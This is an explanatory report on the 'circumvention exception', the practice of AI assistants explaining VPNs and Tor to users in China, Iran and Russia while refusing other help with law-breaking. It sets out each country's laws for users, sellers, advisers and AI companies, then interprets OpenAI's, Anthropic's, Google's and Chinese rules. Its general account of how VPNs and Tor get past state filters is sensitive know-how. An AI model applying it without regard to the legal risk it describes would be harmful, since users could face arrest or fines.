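# Why AI assistants help people get past state internet censorship when they refuse other help with law-breaking

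## What censorship circumvention is and what the law in China, Iran and Russia forbids

Internet censorship circumvention is the use of software to reach websites and services that a state or a network operator has blocked. The usual tools are virtual private networks (VPNs), which many companies sell as ordinary privacy software, and Tor, a free network that volunteers run. Tens of millions of people in Iran and Russia rely on these tools to read foreign news, send messages and use social media that their governments have blocked.

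People also ask AI assistants how to do this. Many people think it is right for assistants to help, even where local law forbids it. In this report, the circumvention exception is assistants' practice of giving this help while refusing most other help with breaking the law. The exception needs a justification that would not also justify helping with tax fraud, and it is not obvious what that justification is.

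The common claim that circumvention "breaks local law" is roughly right in China and half right in Iran, but it is wrong in Russia for someone who only uses a VPN.

### How blocking works and how people get round it

To load a web page, a phone or computer first looks up the site's numerical address (IP address) in a directory called the domain name system. It then sends its request to that address through an internet provider. A state that controls the providers can interfere at either step. It can make the directory return a false address, or order providers to drop all traffic to the real one. It can also install equipment that inspects passing traffic and cuts connections to banned sites.

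Russia has built a system of that last kind. According to Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, a law in force since November 2019 requires every telecommunications operator to install filtering equipment, through which the regulator, Roskomnadzor, can block sites at its own discretion. Iran's central filter can block a website across the whole national network within a few hours, according to the 2024 report on Iran by Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political and internet freedom. Because most sites now encrypt their pages, these filters can identify the site a person is visiting but not the article, so a censor who wants to suppress one article has to block the entire newspaper.

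A VPN gets around these blocks by encrypting traffic on the user's device and sending it to a server in another country, which fetches the page and sends it back. The local provider can see an encrypted stream going to a single foreign address, but not which site the user is visiting. The user has to trust the company that runs the server, because it now knows what the local provider used to know.

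Tor divides that knowledge by sending traffic through several relays, normally three. The user's device wraps the traffic in one layer of encryption for each relay. Each relay removes a layer and can detect only where the traffic came from and where it goes next, so no single relay has both the user's address and the site's. The addresses of most relays are public, which makes them easy to block, so the Tor Project also keeps unlisted entry points for people in countries that block the public ones.

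Neither tool hides that somebody is using it. Mikhail Klimarev, head of the Russian group Internet Protection Society, told The Moscow Times that the authorities can blacklist the addresses of VPN servers or detect the protocols that VPNs use. The Russian regulator now blocks whole ranges of addresses that hosting companies have allotted to VPN services, Human Rights Watch (2026) reports, and Amnezia, one of the most popular services in Russia, took a month and a half to repair the damage from a coordinated attack in June 2026. Some of the blocked addresses came from users' own phones. In April the digital ministry told more than twenty of the largest Russian internet companies to collect information on their clients' VPN use, and the research group RKS Global found at least thirty major apps doing so.

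A shutdown differs from a filter in that the state cuts the links that carry traffic abroad, so a VPN can't reach a foreign server. Iran did this twice in 2026. *Seismic Shifts on the Global Internet* (Vesteinsson, 2026), the overview essay of Freedom House's annual survey *Freedom on the Net*, describes a near-total shutdown of 20 days in January, during the killing of thousands of protesters. A second shutdown lasted about 88 days after the United States and Israel attacked the country in February, the longest nationwide shutdown in the survey's sixteen years. The German migration office (BAMF) dates the second shutdown from 28 February to 26 May in its *Länderkurzinformation Iran Netzaktivitäten und Netzüberwachung* (2026). It notes that people inside the country still had limited access through a free app called Conduit and smuggled terminals for Starlink, the American satellite service.

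Some people never lost their connection. Officials and a few journalists close to the government had "white SIM cards" with open access, and providers sold approved professionals a package called Internet Pro. According to Vesteinsson, it cost five times as much as ordinary service, and subscribers had to consent to surveillance. *After months of blackout, Iran gives internet to select few*, an AFP report in Gulf News, includes an account from an Iranian tech worker who bought the package and could open WhatsApp and Telegram but still needed a VPN for Instagram, X and YouTube. Others bought access on the black market. In Lister and Karimi's (2026) CNN report, *Iran's two-tier internet access fuels anger and exposes cracks in the regime*, a Tehran resident described spending 500,000 to a million tomans on a couple of gigabytes. Average monthly wages are 20 to 35 million tomans.

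### How many people use these tools

The best available figure for Iran comes from a Tehran E-Commerce Association survey, which found in August 2025 that over 86% of Iranians relied on VPNs to reach blocked content, according to TechRadar's *Nearly 90% of Iranians now use a VPN to bypass internet censorship*. Freedom House counted 73.1 million internet users in the country at the start of 2024. If that share applies to them, more than 60 million people relied on VPNs. The country was still mostly online at the time of the survey, which predates both shutdowns of 2026.

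Human Rights Watch gives an estimate of 57 million VPN users in Russia, about 40% of the population. That agrees with a survey by the polling group Russian Field, reported in UNN's *The State Duma stated that VPNs are "dangerous" for Russians* (2026), in which 40% said they actively used a VPN and 74% knew what one was. Russians downloaded VPN apps 9.2 million times in March 2026, fourteen times as often as a year before. Download counts are a less useful measure, though, because many Russians keep several apps in reserve in case one stops working.

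Nobody, including the censors, knows exactly how many people use VPNs. Alexei Kozlyuk of the VPN Guild, a trade association, told The Moscow Times that if Roskomnadzor could track every VPN connection, it could also block them all. The same reasoning applies to China, so any count of VPN users there deserves suspicion.

### A student in Tehran, and four people who might answer for her request

A student in Tehran might tell an AI assistant that a foreign news site will not open and ask how she can read it. This is an ordinary case, because the filters on international news outlets stayed in place after the shutdown ended, as BAMF notes. The cause has to be filtering rather than a shutdown, because a student with no international connection could hardly reach a foreign assistant.

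Four parties might have to answer to a court or a regulator over what happens next. The user is the student. The seller is whoever sells her the VPN or runs it for free. The adviser is anyone who tells her what kind of tool to try or praises one in public, such as a friend or a blogger. If an AI assistant gives the explanation, the fourth party is the company that operates it, because a prosecutor can't charge software. Most statements about whether circumvention is legal don't distinguish between these parties, but the three countries treat them quite differently.

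It also matters whether the adviser is facilitating an act or advocating it. Facilitation means giving practical help that a person can use to carry out the act, while advocacy means arguing that the act is right or urging people to do it. An assistant that explains to the student how a VPN works and what to look for in one is facilitating. If it writes her an essay on why Iran ought to lift its filters, it is advocating, but the essay doesn't help her reach the news site. An adviser can also facilitate without advocating, as when a technician who may have no opinion on censorship explains VPNs.

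### China

China filters traffic where its network connects to the rest of the world, using a system that foreigners call the Great Firewall. The state approves a few VPNs and the firewall blocks most others, according to the consumer guide *Are VPNs Legal?* (Gray, 2026). The guide lists China among countries that restrict VPNs rather than ban them.

General accounts trace China's ban on individuals using unapproved VPNs to the State Council's interim provisions on international networking, issued in 1996 and revised in 1997. These require international connections to run through channels that the state telecommunications network provides, and forbid any organisation or person to set up or use others. Officials treat an unapproved VPN as one of the forbidden channels, though a defence lawyer might object that VPN traffic physically leaves the country through the state's own gateways. The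 police can order the user to disconnect, issue a warning and add a fine. The maximum fine is usually given as 15,000 yuan (around $2,100), and the fines on individuals reported in the press were well below that.

Sellers run a far greater risk. Chinese prosecutors have charged them with operating an illegal business or with supplying tools for breaking into computer systems, and both offences carry prison terms. In the best-known case, a Guangxi court sentenced a man in 2017 to five and a half years in prison for selling VPN access. These figures are old and come mostly from second-hand sources, so anyone relying on them should first read the current laws.

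The recent changes matter more for advisers and foreign companies. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Hunton's *CAC Issues Amendment to the Cybersecurity Law of China* (2025), a law firm's note to clients, it lets the authorities act against overseas organisations and individuals for any activity that endangers cybersecurity in China, where the earlier text covered only specific illegal acts. If the consequences are serious, the authorities may also freeze the offender's property. Officials could stretch "endangering cybersecurity" to cover a foreign company's advice on VPNs, though this is a guess, not a report that they have done so.

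China's Ministry of Public Security published a second measure, a 68-article draft law on cybercrime, on 31 January 2026. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026) criticises the draft for its reach beyond China's borders and for vague offences such as "disrupting online order". The draft would also tighten the real-name registration that the authorities have required of internet users since at least 2012. Registration makes it easier to find whoever posts instructions for getting past the firewall.

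### Iran

Iran has a prohibition on VPNs and, on the better reading, no crime of using one.

The prohibition comes from the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, a policy body controlled by the Supreme Leader. According to *Tightening the Net* (2024), a briefing by the freedom-of-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, the council approved the decree in November 2023 and Ali Khamenei endorsed it on 9 January 2024. The council's secretary, Mohammad Amin Aghamiri, circulated it for implementation on 19 February. The decree's sixth section allows VPNs where the law permits them and adds that "otherwise, it is prohibited".

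After a public outcry, officials began to retreat, though inconsistently. On 20 February Aghamiri expressed regret that VPN use had grown and said the council was looking for ways to solve the problem. The next day he said the decree targeted government agencies and "not the people". The government's spokesman called the timing of the announcement a mistake and said agencies were looking for a suitable moment for a nationwide ban. Nobody had amended the section by the time ARTICLE 19 published its briefing that July. Iranian citizens also could not ask the Administrative Justice Court to strike it down, because parliament had removed the council's decrees from that court's jurisdiction in May 2023.

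Filterwatch (2024), a group that monitors Iranian internet policy, argues that a user who ignores the decree does not commit a crime. Article 2 of the Islamic Penal Code counts conduct as a crime only if the law specifies a punishment for it, and the decree specifies none. Freedom House reports that some analysts go further and hold that the council exceeded its powers.

Officials who want to punish circumvention have therefore relied on an older statute, the Computer Crimes Act. Under its first article, in a translation published by the Council of Europe, anyone who gains access without authority to data or systems "protected under security measures" faces 91 days to a year in prison, or a fine. The telecommunications minister declared in 2017 that circumvention was illegal. Center for Human Rights in Iran's *The Minister is Wrong* answered that the act does not mention people who visit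 blocked sites, and cited Iranian lawyers who read the article as a provision against hackers. Filterwatch takes the same view. The wording supports this reading, since a newspaper that publishes to the world has no security measure against readers, and someone else installed the filter that blocks the student.

The law on selling VPNs is less clear. Freedom House states that the authorities criminalised the sale and distribution of VPNs in 2023, but Filterwatch, writing in March 2024, states that Iranian law does not make it a crime to produce, sell or use them. These accounts conflict, and Filterwatch's is the more reliable on what the law says because it argues from the text of the code and shows its reasoning. Its reading is still a poor guide to whether sellers are safe. President Masoud Pezeshkian publicly backed a campaign against the VPN trade in October 2024, yet Vesteinsson reports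 that the government itself raised the prices of state-backed VPNs during the 2026 blackout. The state therefore seems to object more to certain sellers than to the sale of VPNs in general.

Iranian legislators can write clear rules when they want to punish people. They have set separate, explicit penalties for users and suppliers of unlicensed satellite equipment, but nothing as clear for VPNs. The espionage bill that Filterwatch (2025) analysed in August 2025 forbids people to use, buy, sell or import unlicensed satellite equipment such as Starlink terminals. Personal use carries a Grade 6 prison sentence, while installing or importing the equipment for distribution carries a heavier Grade 5 sentence. The bill had become law by October. Under that law, distribution can carry the death penalty if the offender acts with intent to oppose the system or to spy and counts as an "enemy force",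 according to AsiaNews (2025).

Wartime practice has made even that less clear. Index on Censorship's *Offline by decree* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the authorities warned that merely trying to reach the global internet could lead to prosecution for "collaborating with the enemy". It is hard to establish how often they act on such warnings. *'No internet, no income'*, published by the Israeli outlet Ynet nearly two months into the wartime shutdown, says that state media routinely report arrests of people for using illegal VPNs or Starlink. BAMF, which has reason to be careful because its reports help German officials decide asylum claims, confirms arrests over the purchase and sale of Starlink terminals but calls it unclear whether, and how far, the state takes action against VPN use. Its remark on VPNs rests on an article from 2024, so it cannot rule out the arrests Ynet describes.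 An Iranian who uses a VPN probably runs some risk of arrest in times of tension, though the legal basis for the arrest would be weak.

### Russia

In Russia, Article 15.8 of the Law on Information, in force since November 2017, requires VPN owners to stop customers in the country from reaching sites on the state's blacklist. Telecommunications operators must block any service whose owner refuses. A VPN that blocks the blacklisted sites is lawful, and so is a company network that staff use for the firm's own technical purposes. By February 2026 the authorities had blocked at least 469 services under this law, according to Human Rights Watch.

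Russia's digital ministry drafted a bill in autumn 2026 that would require Russian hosting companies to refuse servers for a year to anyone who has put a non-compliant VPN on one, and to check each client against a register of offenders. CNews' *По VPN в России нанесен удар* (2026), a Russian technology news report, notes that the wording also covers proxy services, without which the messenger Telegram has barely worked in Russia since February.

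Using a VPN is not itself illegal in Russia. Meduza said so outright at the end of April 2026 in *Месяц назад начался новый крестовый поход Кремля против VPN*, a review of a month of new restrictions, and The Moscow Times reported the same that month. Anton Gorelkin, deputy head of the parliamentary committee on information policy, has repeatedly said that parliament is not planning to fine users. But the digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, said his ministry had orders to reduce VPN use. He said fines would have been one way to do that, but the ministry disliked the idea and was seeking a compromise. Accounts from the autumn of 2026 describe harsher blocking and new plans for fees, but no penalty for using a VPN. The latest of them, Meduza's *Russia still hasn't found an effective way to curb VPNs*, covers a late October proposal to route all foreign traffic through the filtering equipment.

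Two Russian laws from 2025 do affect users in limited ways. One fines people who deliberately search for "extremist" material, whether or not they use a VPN. The other makes VPN use an aggravating circumstance in certain crimes, so a court may give a heavier sentence to someone convicted of one of them. The first two such cases that journalists found, by April 2026, both involved people who had bought drugs online. In July, parliament was considering a broader bill that would make using a VPN or artificial intelligence in a crime an aggravating circumstance. Anton Tkachev, a member of parliament, said the bill would not affect lawful uses and might pass in the autumn, according to Parlamentskaya Gazeta's *Депутат заявил, что новый список отягчающих обстоятельств не ставит VPN вне закона* (2026).

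Most of the pressure on users works through inconvenience. By mid-April 2026, the state services portal, the largest bank, the railways and the main online shops were blocking visitors who had a VPN switched on, because the ministry had threatened to remove these services from the list of sites that stay reachable during shutdowns.

In Russia, people who advise others on circumvention face more legal risk than people who only use it. Since 1 September 2025 Russia has fined people for advertising VPN services. The fines are 50,000 to 80,000 rubles for a private individual, 80,000 to 150,000 for an official and 200,000 to 500,000 for a company, according to RBC's *Горелкин заявил, что в России не введут штрафы за использование VPN*. (The Moscow Times gives 150,000 as the maximum for individuals, which appears to be the figure for officials.) In RBC's *В Госдуме вновь заверили в отсутствии планов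 штрафовать за работу с VPN*, from January 2026, Gorelkin describes the ban more broadly, saying that it covers both advertisements for ways around the blocks and calls to use them. Meduza dates the ban to 2024 and Human Rights Watch dates it to 2025, probably because a 2024 rule allowed the regulator to block material that promotes circumvention and the 2025 law added the fines.

In Russia, a blogger who recommends a VPN to her followers may be fined 50,000 rubles, while a follower who uses it to read a banned newspaper every morning may owe nothing. The law is unusual in punishing someone for encouraging a lawful act. In most areas of law, helping with an act is an offence because the act itself is one.

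The Russian ban on promotion covers advertising and calls to action, which are close to advocacy as defined above. A neutral account of how VPNs work is facilitation, and the only Russian rule clearly aimed at that is a 2018 order forbidding internet providers to include information about ways to reach blocked sites in the notice that appears when a site is blocked. Russian advertising law defines an advertisement as information for an indefinite circle of people that draws attention to a product. A private reply to one person's question fits that definition badly, but the fit is somewhat better if the reply praises a particular VPN and a company's software gives it to everyone who asks. The published fines do not show where a Russian court would draw the line.

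### The company whose AI explains it

None of these laws was written with AI assistants in mind. To act against one, a government would have to use a rule it wrote for someone else, and China, Iran and Russia each have a rule that might apply.

Russia could treat the answer as an advertisement or order the company to remove it. It already issues such orders to foreign platforms. In February 2026 a court fined Google 22.8 million rubles, about $300,000, for not removing VPN apps from its store. Apple has removed such apps at Russia's demand. China could use the overseas clause of its amended Cybersecurity Law. Iran's User Protection Bill would require foreign technology companies to open offices in the country and obey censorship requests or risk being blocked. Parliament never passed the bill, but Freedom House reports that the government has put parts of it into effect.

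It is unclear whether China, Iran or Russia has used such a power against a chatbot for giving advice on VPNs. Vesteinsson's review of recent AI regulation, including rules on labels, impersonation and harassment, describes no such case. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the review only gives selected examples and a censor can block a service without giving a reason. Russian users may also need a VPN before they can ask a chatbot about one. One Moscow man told The Moscow Times that he had needed a VPN to reach ChatGPT, among other things.

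### The rules person by person

Whether circumvention breaks local law depends on the country and on who is doing it. The table gives the legal position for each and marks the disputed points.

| Person | Country | Rule | Penalty | Known enforcement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User | China | State Council provisions on international networking (1996, revised 1997) | Warning; fine, ceiling usually given as 15,000 yuan | Press reports of smaller fines |
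| User | Iran | Decree of the Supreme Council of Cyberspace (2024); Computer Crimes Act, Article 1, on a disputed reading; 2025 law on satellite equipment | None in the decree; 91 days to a year, or a fine, under Article 1; prison for satellite equipment | Arrests over VPNs and Starlink, according to Ynet; extent of action against VPN use unclear, according to BAMF |
| User | Russia | No ban on use; 2025 laws on searches for "extremist" material and on VPN use in crimes | Fine for the search; heavier sentence for the crime | Two drug cases by April 2026 |
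| Seller | China | Criminal law on illegal business and on intrusion tools | Prison | Five and a half years in a 2017 case |
| Seller | Iran | Disputed for VPNs; 2025 law on satellite equipment | Unclear for VPNs; prison, in some cases death, for distributing satellite equipment | Arrests over Starlink sales |
| Seller | Russia | Law on Information, Article 15.8 (2017) | Blocking of the service; a bill would add a year's ban from Russian hosting | At least 469 services blocked by February 2026 |
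| Adviser | China | Vague speech offences in the 2026 draft law on cybercrime | Depends on the final text | Unclear |
| Adviser | Iran | No offence specific to advice found; wartime warnings about "collaborating with the enemy" | Unclear | Unclear |
| Adviser | Russia | Ban on advertising circumvention and on calls to use it | 50,000 to 80,000 rubles for an individual | Unclear |
| AI company | China | Cybersecurity Law as amended in 2026 | Freezing of property and other sanctions, if consequences are serious | Unclear |
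| AI company | Iran | User Protection Bill, partly in effect without a vote | Blocking | Unclear |
| AI company | Russia | Advertising ban, if an answer counts as an advertisement; removal orders | 200,000 to 500,000 rubles under the advertising ban | None known over chatbot advice; Google fined over VPN apps |

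## What published AI policies say about illegal acts and censorship

AI companies' own rules mostly determine what an assistant tells the student in Tehran, because no state is known to have punished a company over a chatbot's advice on VPNs.

Those rules appear in two kinds of document. A usage policy is part of the contract with customers and lists what they may not do with the product. A behaviour document describes how the model should respond, and the company trains the model to follow it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, calls its behaviour document the Model Spec, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its own a constitution. The two kinds of document may lead to different answers, because a company can forbid its customers to do something without instructing its model to refuse.

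The student could ask, "How do I set up a VPN?" People everywhere ask this, often to work from home or use a café's wifi safely. She could also write, "VPNs are banned here, how do I get one?" A useful answer would be much the same either way, but by mentioning the ban she reveals that she means to get around it, and some published rules depend on what a user has revealed.

### OpenAI's rule on obeying the law

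OpenAI (2025) detailed its position in the Model Spec of 27 October 2025, which it has since revised. The Model Spec gives each instruction a level of authority. Root-level instructions rank highest, and nothing in a conversation can override them. System-level instructions rank next, and only OpenAI can change them. App developers and users can adjust the several levels below that.

Under OpenAI's system-level instruction "Comply with applicable laws", the assistant should operate within the legal constraints that apply to it. These include local law for "local deployments" of a model, presumably versions offered for a particular country. OpenAI says the constraints may depend on where the developer and the user are.

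The clause covers only the assistant's own actions, so it would rule out explaining a VPN to the student only if the explanation broke a law that binds the assistant or its maker. Iran has no known offence of giving such advice, so the clause allows the assistant to answer both versions of her question. A version of ChatGPT made for Russia would be a harder case, because Russia bans advertising ways around censorship. So would one made for China, where the rules on online speech are vague enough to cover almost anything.

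OpenAI also makes this duty subject to a set of "red-line principles", which open with a commitment to human safety and human rights. For example, nobody may use the models for persecution or mass surveillance, or to erode participation in civic processes. If Iran passed a law requiring assistants to report dissidents, OpenAI's models should not comply. But most of these principles prohibit misuse and don't entitle the student to a model's help.

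One OpenAI principle comes closer to covering censorship. Under it, people using OpenAI's own consumer products should have easy access to trustworthy "safety-critical information" from the models. During the air strikes of 2026, this would have given a student a good claim to help with finding out which districts were under attack, but not with opening Instagram. Even the stronger claim is to facts the model itself can supply, so the principle supports telling her where the strikes are more directly than telling her how to reach a newspaper.

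When local law does force the assistant to omit information, OpenAI also requires it to tell the user what type of information is missing and why, without revealing the information itself. If a Russian version of ChatGPT had to leave out advice on VPNs, each affected answer would include a notice saying so.

### What OpenAI means by "illicit"

A stricter root-level clause, "Do not facilitate or encourage illicit behavior", covers guidance, instructions and actionable steps, all of which count as facilitation in the sense used here. The assistant must also refuse a user who indicates illicit intent, even if it would have given someone else the same information, because OpenAI regards helping that user as an implicit endorsement. A related root-level clause bars detailed, actionable steps for activities that are illicit or could cause harm.

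The assistant can clearly answer the student's plain question. Writing in Persian, or from Tehran, does not count as stating an illicit purpose. Under "Assume best intentions", another root-level clause, the assistant reads ambiguous requests charitably and refuses only where its instructions require it to. It must not ask her why she wants a VPN in order to decide whether to help.

The assistant may have to refuse her other question. OpenAI illustrates the clause with two requests about a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre. The assistant should give the volume, with a note about safety, to a user who simply asks for it, but should refuse a user who wants help building the bomb and needs the volume to buy enough explosives, although the arithmetic is identical. The student's two questions differ in the same way. If getting a VPN in Tehran is illicit, the assistant has to refuse her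 as soon as she mentions the ban. Appealing to her good intentions would not help much, because OpenAI's default is inaction when two root-level principles conflict.

The result depends on what "illicit" means, which OpenAI does not define in the clause. The word can mean "illegal", "improper" or "disapproved of". A wide reading covers anything illegal where the user lives, while a narrow one covers only serious wrongs, or acts that nearly every legal system punishes.

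The examples favour the narrow reading. In these clauses and the ones around them, OpenAI mentions explosives, shooting someone, a recipe for methamphetamine, shoplifting and a forged doctor's signature, all of which are crimes almost everywhere. This is only modest evidence, since people who write rules tend to illustrate them with clear cases. Against the narrow reading, OpenAI lists the violation of laws among the things root-level instructions exist to prevent, without limiting this to good or widely shared laws.

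The wide reading has awkward consequences. Because the clause is at the root level, OpenAI could not use a system message to let its assistant help the student, and would have to rewrite the Model Spec. OpenAI would also be enforcing every government's bans, but only against users who mention them, and a user who understood this could ask again without mentioning the ban.

Stated intent is also a weaker reason to refuse here than in the bomb case. Very few people who ask for the volume of a large sphere are building a bomb, so the assistant learns something alarming when a user says she is. Nearly everyone in Iran who asks about VPNs lives under the same decree and wants to get past the same filters. If the assistant already knows where the student is, her remark about the ban gives it almost no new information about what she will do.

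The user may also be wrong about the law. A user in Moscow who writes "VPNs are banned here" is mistaken, and the student in Tehran is only half right. Read literally, OpenAI's clause would require the assistant to refuse the Moscow user, even though the intended act is lawful. A sensible assistant would correct the mistake and then answer. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), a later update, on 18 August 2026, clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises.

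An assistant that refuses the student's request may still give her neutral facts about the ban and the possible consequences of breaking it. It may also help with her underlying aim by other means. In the example of the doctor's signature, the assistant declines to help a user forge the signature to speed up an insurance claim, but offers help with the delay. The student wants to read foreign news, so the assistant could tell her what the foreign press is reporting, although a summary from an American company's software is a poor substitute for a newspaper.

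Translation is another possible route. OpenAI lets the assistant translate or summarise text that the user supplies, even if the assistant could not have written it, because the user already has the content. One of its examples is a request to translate a question about where to buy cannabis into German. The student might paste in an English guide to VPNs and ask for it in Persian. But this permission lifts only the limits on restricted and sensitive content, and the clause on illicit behaviour still applies. On the wide reading, she would get her translation if she did not mention the ban. If the guide contained a mistake and the assistant knew what she wanted the guide for, it would have to leave the mistake in.

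OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company's models follow the order of authority rather than their own view of what is good for society. So OpenAI's assistant is not supposed to settle the matter by deciding that Iran's law is unjust. If it helps the student after she mentions the ban, the justification has to come from how OpenAI interprets "illicit".

### How OpenAI's wording has changed

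The original wording was stricter. *Introducing the Model Spec*, from OpenAI, lists "Comply with applicable laws" among the rules in the first version, of May 2024. Under that rule, the assistant was not to "promote, facilitate, or engage in illegal activity". *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a commentary from Mowshowitz's newsletter on AI, quotes this line and objects that American law, at least, doesn't require this. In a Verge article from the time, reposted by The Verge Today, Joanne Jang of OpenAI raised another difficulty, which was whose law models should follow.

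Under the 2024 wording, an assistant that knew about the Iranian decree could hardly have helped the student if she mentioned the ban. If it knew she was in Tehran, even answering her plain question would have been doubtful. By October 2025 OpenAI had split the rule into two clauses, one on the assistant's own compliance with the law and one on helping users. In the second, OpenAI replaced "illegal" with "illicit". That made room for the circumvention exception, whether or not anyone at OpenAI intended it.

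OpenAI has revised the document at least three times since. The December 2025 update mainly concerned teenagers, and OpenAI did not mention the clauses on law or illicit behaviour in its summaries of that update or the August 2026 one.

The revision of 29 October 2026 was larger. OpenAI reorganised the whole document around five values, including harm minimisation and human agency, and announced it in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Mowshowitz (2026) compared the old and new texts in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. He found the red-line principles unchanged and the order of authority basically the same, but noticed that OpenAI now puts more weight on preventing violations of applicable laws when it explains what root-level rules are for. He thought this was a change for the worse. It also makes the wide reading of "illicit" a little more plausible.

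The new material on human agency supports helping the student. As Mowshowitz describes it, the model should warn people when it thinks they are making a bad choice, but then leave the choice to them. Under that principle, the model would tell her about the risk of arrest and then explain VPNs. It is less clear that OpenAI would apply the principle to illegal choices.

His main criticism of the revision is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach the model how to handle difficult cases. A worked example about a VPN in a country that bans them would have answered this criticism well. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the company said its current models do not yet fully reflect the new text.

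### Anthropic's usage policy

Anthropic's rules for customers are more specific about whose law counts. The current version of its *Usage Policy*, in force since November 2026, begins its list of prohibitions with illegal activity. That section covers drugs, trafficking and intellectual property, then bars customers from using the products to violate any other applicable laws or regulations "in your jurisdiction", which for the student means Iran.

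A literal reading therefore gives a different result in each country. The table compares this reading with the wide reading of OpenAI's clause, in which "illicit" means illegal where the user lives.

| Country | A private person's use of an unapproved VPN | Anthropic's ban on breaking local law | OpenAI's assistant, if the user mentions a ban |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Unlawful, with a fine | Applies | Refuses |
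| Iran | Prohibited by decree, with no penalty | Probably applies, since a regulation without a penalty is still a regulation | Probably refuses |
| Russia | Lawful | Does not apply | Should correct the mistake and answer |

On this reading, the companies' rules give the most support to the government with the clearest ban. That will seem odd to anyone who thinks people in China have as good a claim to foreign news as people in Russia.

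The student would have a weak defence if she replied that she only asked Claude a question and that any breach of the decree happened later, on other software. Anthropic would probably not accept that argument from a customer who asked how to make an illegal drug and then made it elsewhere.

A more convincing argument for helping people get past censorship could rest on the purpose of Anthropic's policy, which the company says is to stop its products from causing or contributing to real-world harm. It is hard to say who is harmed when a student reads a blocked newspaper. But the same argument would cover many other illegal acts that do little harm, and the policy contains no general permission for harmless ones.

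Two other prohibitions could seem to apply to the student if read out of context. The first forbids customers to "bypass security controls" without authorisation, and lists monitoring tools among the examples. A national filter monitors traffic, and a VPN gets past it without the operator's permission, but the clause is part of a list about hacking into other people's systems, alongside malware and stolen access. The second forbids customers to circumvent the guardrails or terms of other platforms and services. That might apply to someone who uses a VPN to get around a streaming company's terms, but a state's filter is not a platform whose terms the student has accepted. Separately, Anthropic bars access to its products from regions it does not serve.

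The policy is much clearer about people who censor the internet than about people who try to get past censorship. Customers may not use Claude to analyse or identify specific content to censor on behalf of a government organisation. They also may not track people's online activity without consent, or use the model in law enforcement in ways that impair civil liberties or human rights. An official in Tehran who asked Claude to pick out articles for the state's filter to block would break these rules.

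The censorship ban shows that Anthropic does not want to contribute to state censorship, but it does not establish that customers may evade such censorship. Similarly, a printer can refuse to print both government propaganda and an illegal newspaper. The ban still allows ordinary content moderation, provided that nobody uses it for a prohibited purpose, and Anthropic may agree different restrictions with certain government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

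The policy also requires organisations to have a qualified person review AI advice about an individual's own legal liability before the individual receives it. General explanations of what a law says are exempt. If an Iranian rights group built a helpline on Claude, the model could explain the decree on VPNs to callers, but a lawyer would have to review any advice that a particular caller was safe from prosecution.

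### Anthropic's constitution

The student must follow the usage policy, but Claude's own conduct depends more on the constitution, a document in which Anthropic explains how it wants the model to think and behave. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI relies on rules of action, while Anthropic's constitution emphasises character and virtue. With fewer rules to apply, Claude has to weigh more considerations when someone asks about VPNs.

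The constitution Anthropic published in January 2026 lists considerations for Claude to balance when deciding whether a request is harmful. Several favour the student, including access to information, privacy, personal autonomy and political freedom. The list also includes the rule of law and legitimate authority, and Anthropic does not rank the considerations. Anthropic treats harm that Claude causes directly as worse than harm that happens through another person's free choice, much as a burglar is more to blame than someone who taught him to pick locks.

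The constitution also has an example like OpenAI's pair of bomb questions. Claude should explain how to whittle a knife, but refuse if the user adds that he wants to kill his sister with it. The stated purpose matters there because it is murderous. The student's request for a banned VPN shows that she means to break the law, but not that she wants to hurt anyone. Anthropic also suggests that Claude imagine everyone who might send a given message and choose the reply that would work best across all of them. Of a thousand Iranians who write "VPNs are banned here, how do I get one?", most presumably want news, messaging or social media. The few criminals among them can learn about VPNs from the many Iranians who already use one.

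Anthropic tells Claude to lean towards respecting people's autonomy when they want help with an activity that endangers only themselves, but its example specifies a legal activity. A student who risks arrest by using a VPN endangers mainly herself, but the passage doesn't support helping her if the decree banning VPNs counts as law.

Anthropic's section on concentrations of power bears on whether Iran's decree should carry weight. Anthropic worries that AI could help small groups seize or entrench power illegitimately. It offers three tests of legitimacy: whether people gain power by a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. Iran's decree does badly on accountability, since citizens cannot challenge it in the administrative court. Anthropic adds that Claude may care about checks and balances even where no law requires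 them.

These passages are mainly meant to stop Claude from helping the powerful, and they do not tell it to help citizens break the law. But the constitution gives weight to *legitimate* authority, and Claude could reasonably conclude that this decree deserves less deference than a tax code. The text as a whole permits Claude to answer either version of the student's question and probably favours answering, though another model trained on the same text might give more weight to the rule of law and refuse.

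### Other companies and the Chinese rules

Other American companies, including Microsoft, Meta and xAI, had general bans on illegal use in the terms they published up to 2025. The December 2024 version of Google's policy on prohibited uses of generative AI also forbids illegal activity and violations of applicable law, but Google may make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where substantial benefits to the public outweigh the harms.

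That last phrase comes closest to a written basis for the circumvention exception. One could argue that access to foreign news is a substantial public benefit and that a VPN does little harm. But the clause does not mention censorship, and Google decides when to apply it, so a user in Tehran could not rely on it in advance.

Chinese companies must follow state rules, mainly the interim measures on generative AI services, in force since August 2023. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and keep their models from producing content that Chinese law prohibits. A provider that discovers someone using its service for illegal activity must respond, for instance with a warning or suspension. It must also keep records and report the matter to the authorities.

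A student in Chengdu who tells a Chinese chatbot that VPNs are banned and asks for one therefore faces a different kind of risk. Asking is probably not illegal in itself, so the company may have no duty to report her. But it has every reason to refuse, and it holds a record of what she asked. The measures apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, not to a copy of a Chinese model that someone downloads and runs in another country, although that copy may still behave as it was trained to.

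### An unwritten exception

OpenAI's October 2025 clauses on law-breaking and Anthropic's usage policy do not mention VPNs, Tor or other ways around a state's blocks. The exception for circumvention depends on how the companies interpret general words such as "illicit" and "harm", and on what they reward in training. OpenAI acknowledges that the public version of the Model Spec may not include every detail, so it may have unpublished guidance on VPNs.

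The companies may prefer not to put a position in writing. A Chinese regulator who wanted to act against a foreign company could use a published promise to help people evade China's firewall as evidence. OpenAI lists protecting itself from legal and reputational harm among the goals of the Model Spec. By not publishing a position, companies also avoid an argument about which other bad laws deserve the same treatment.

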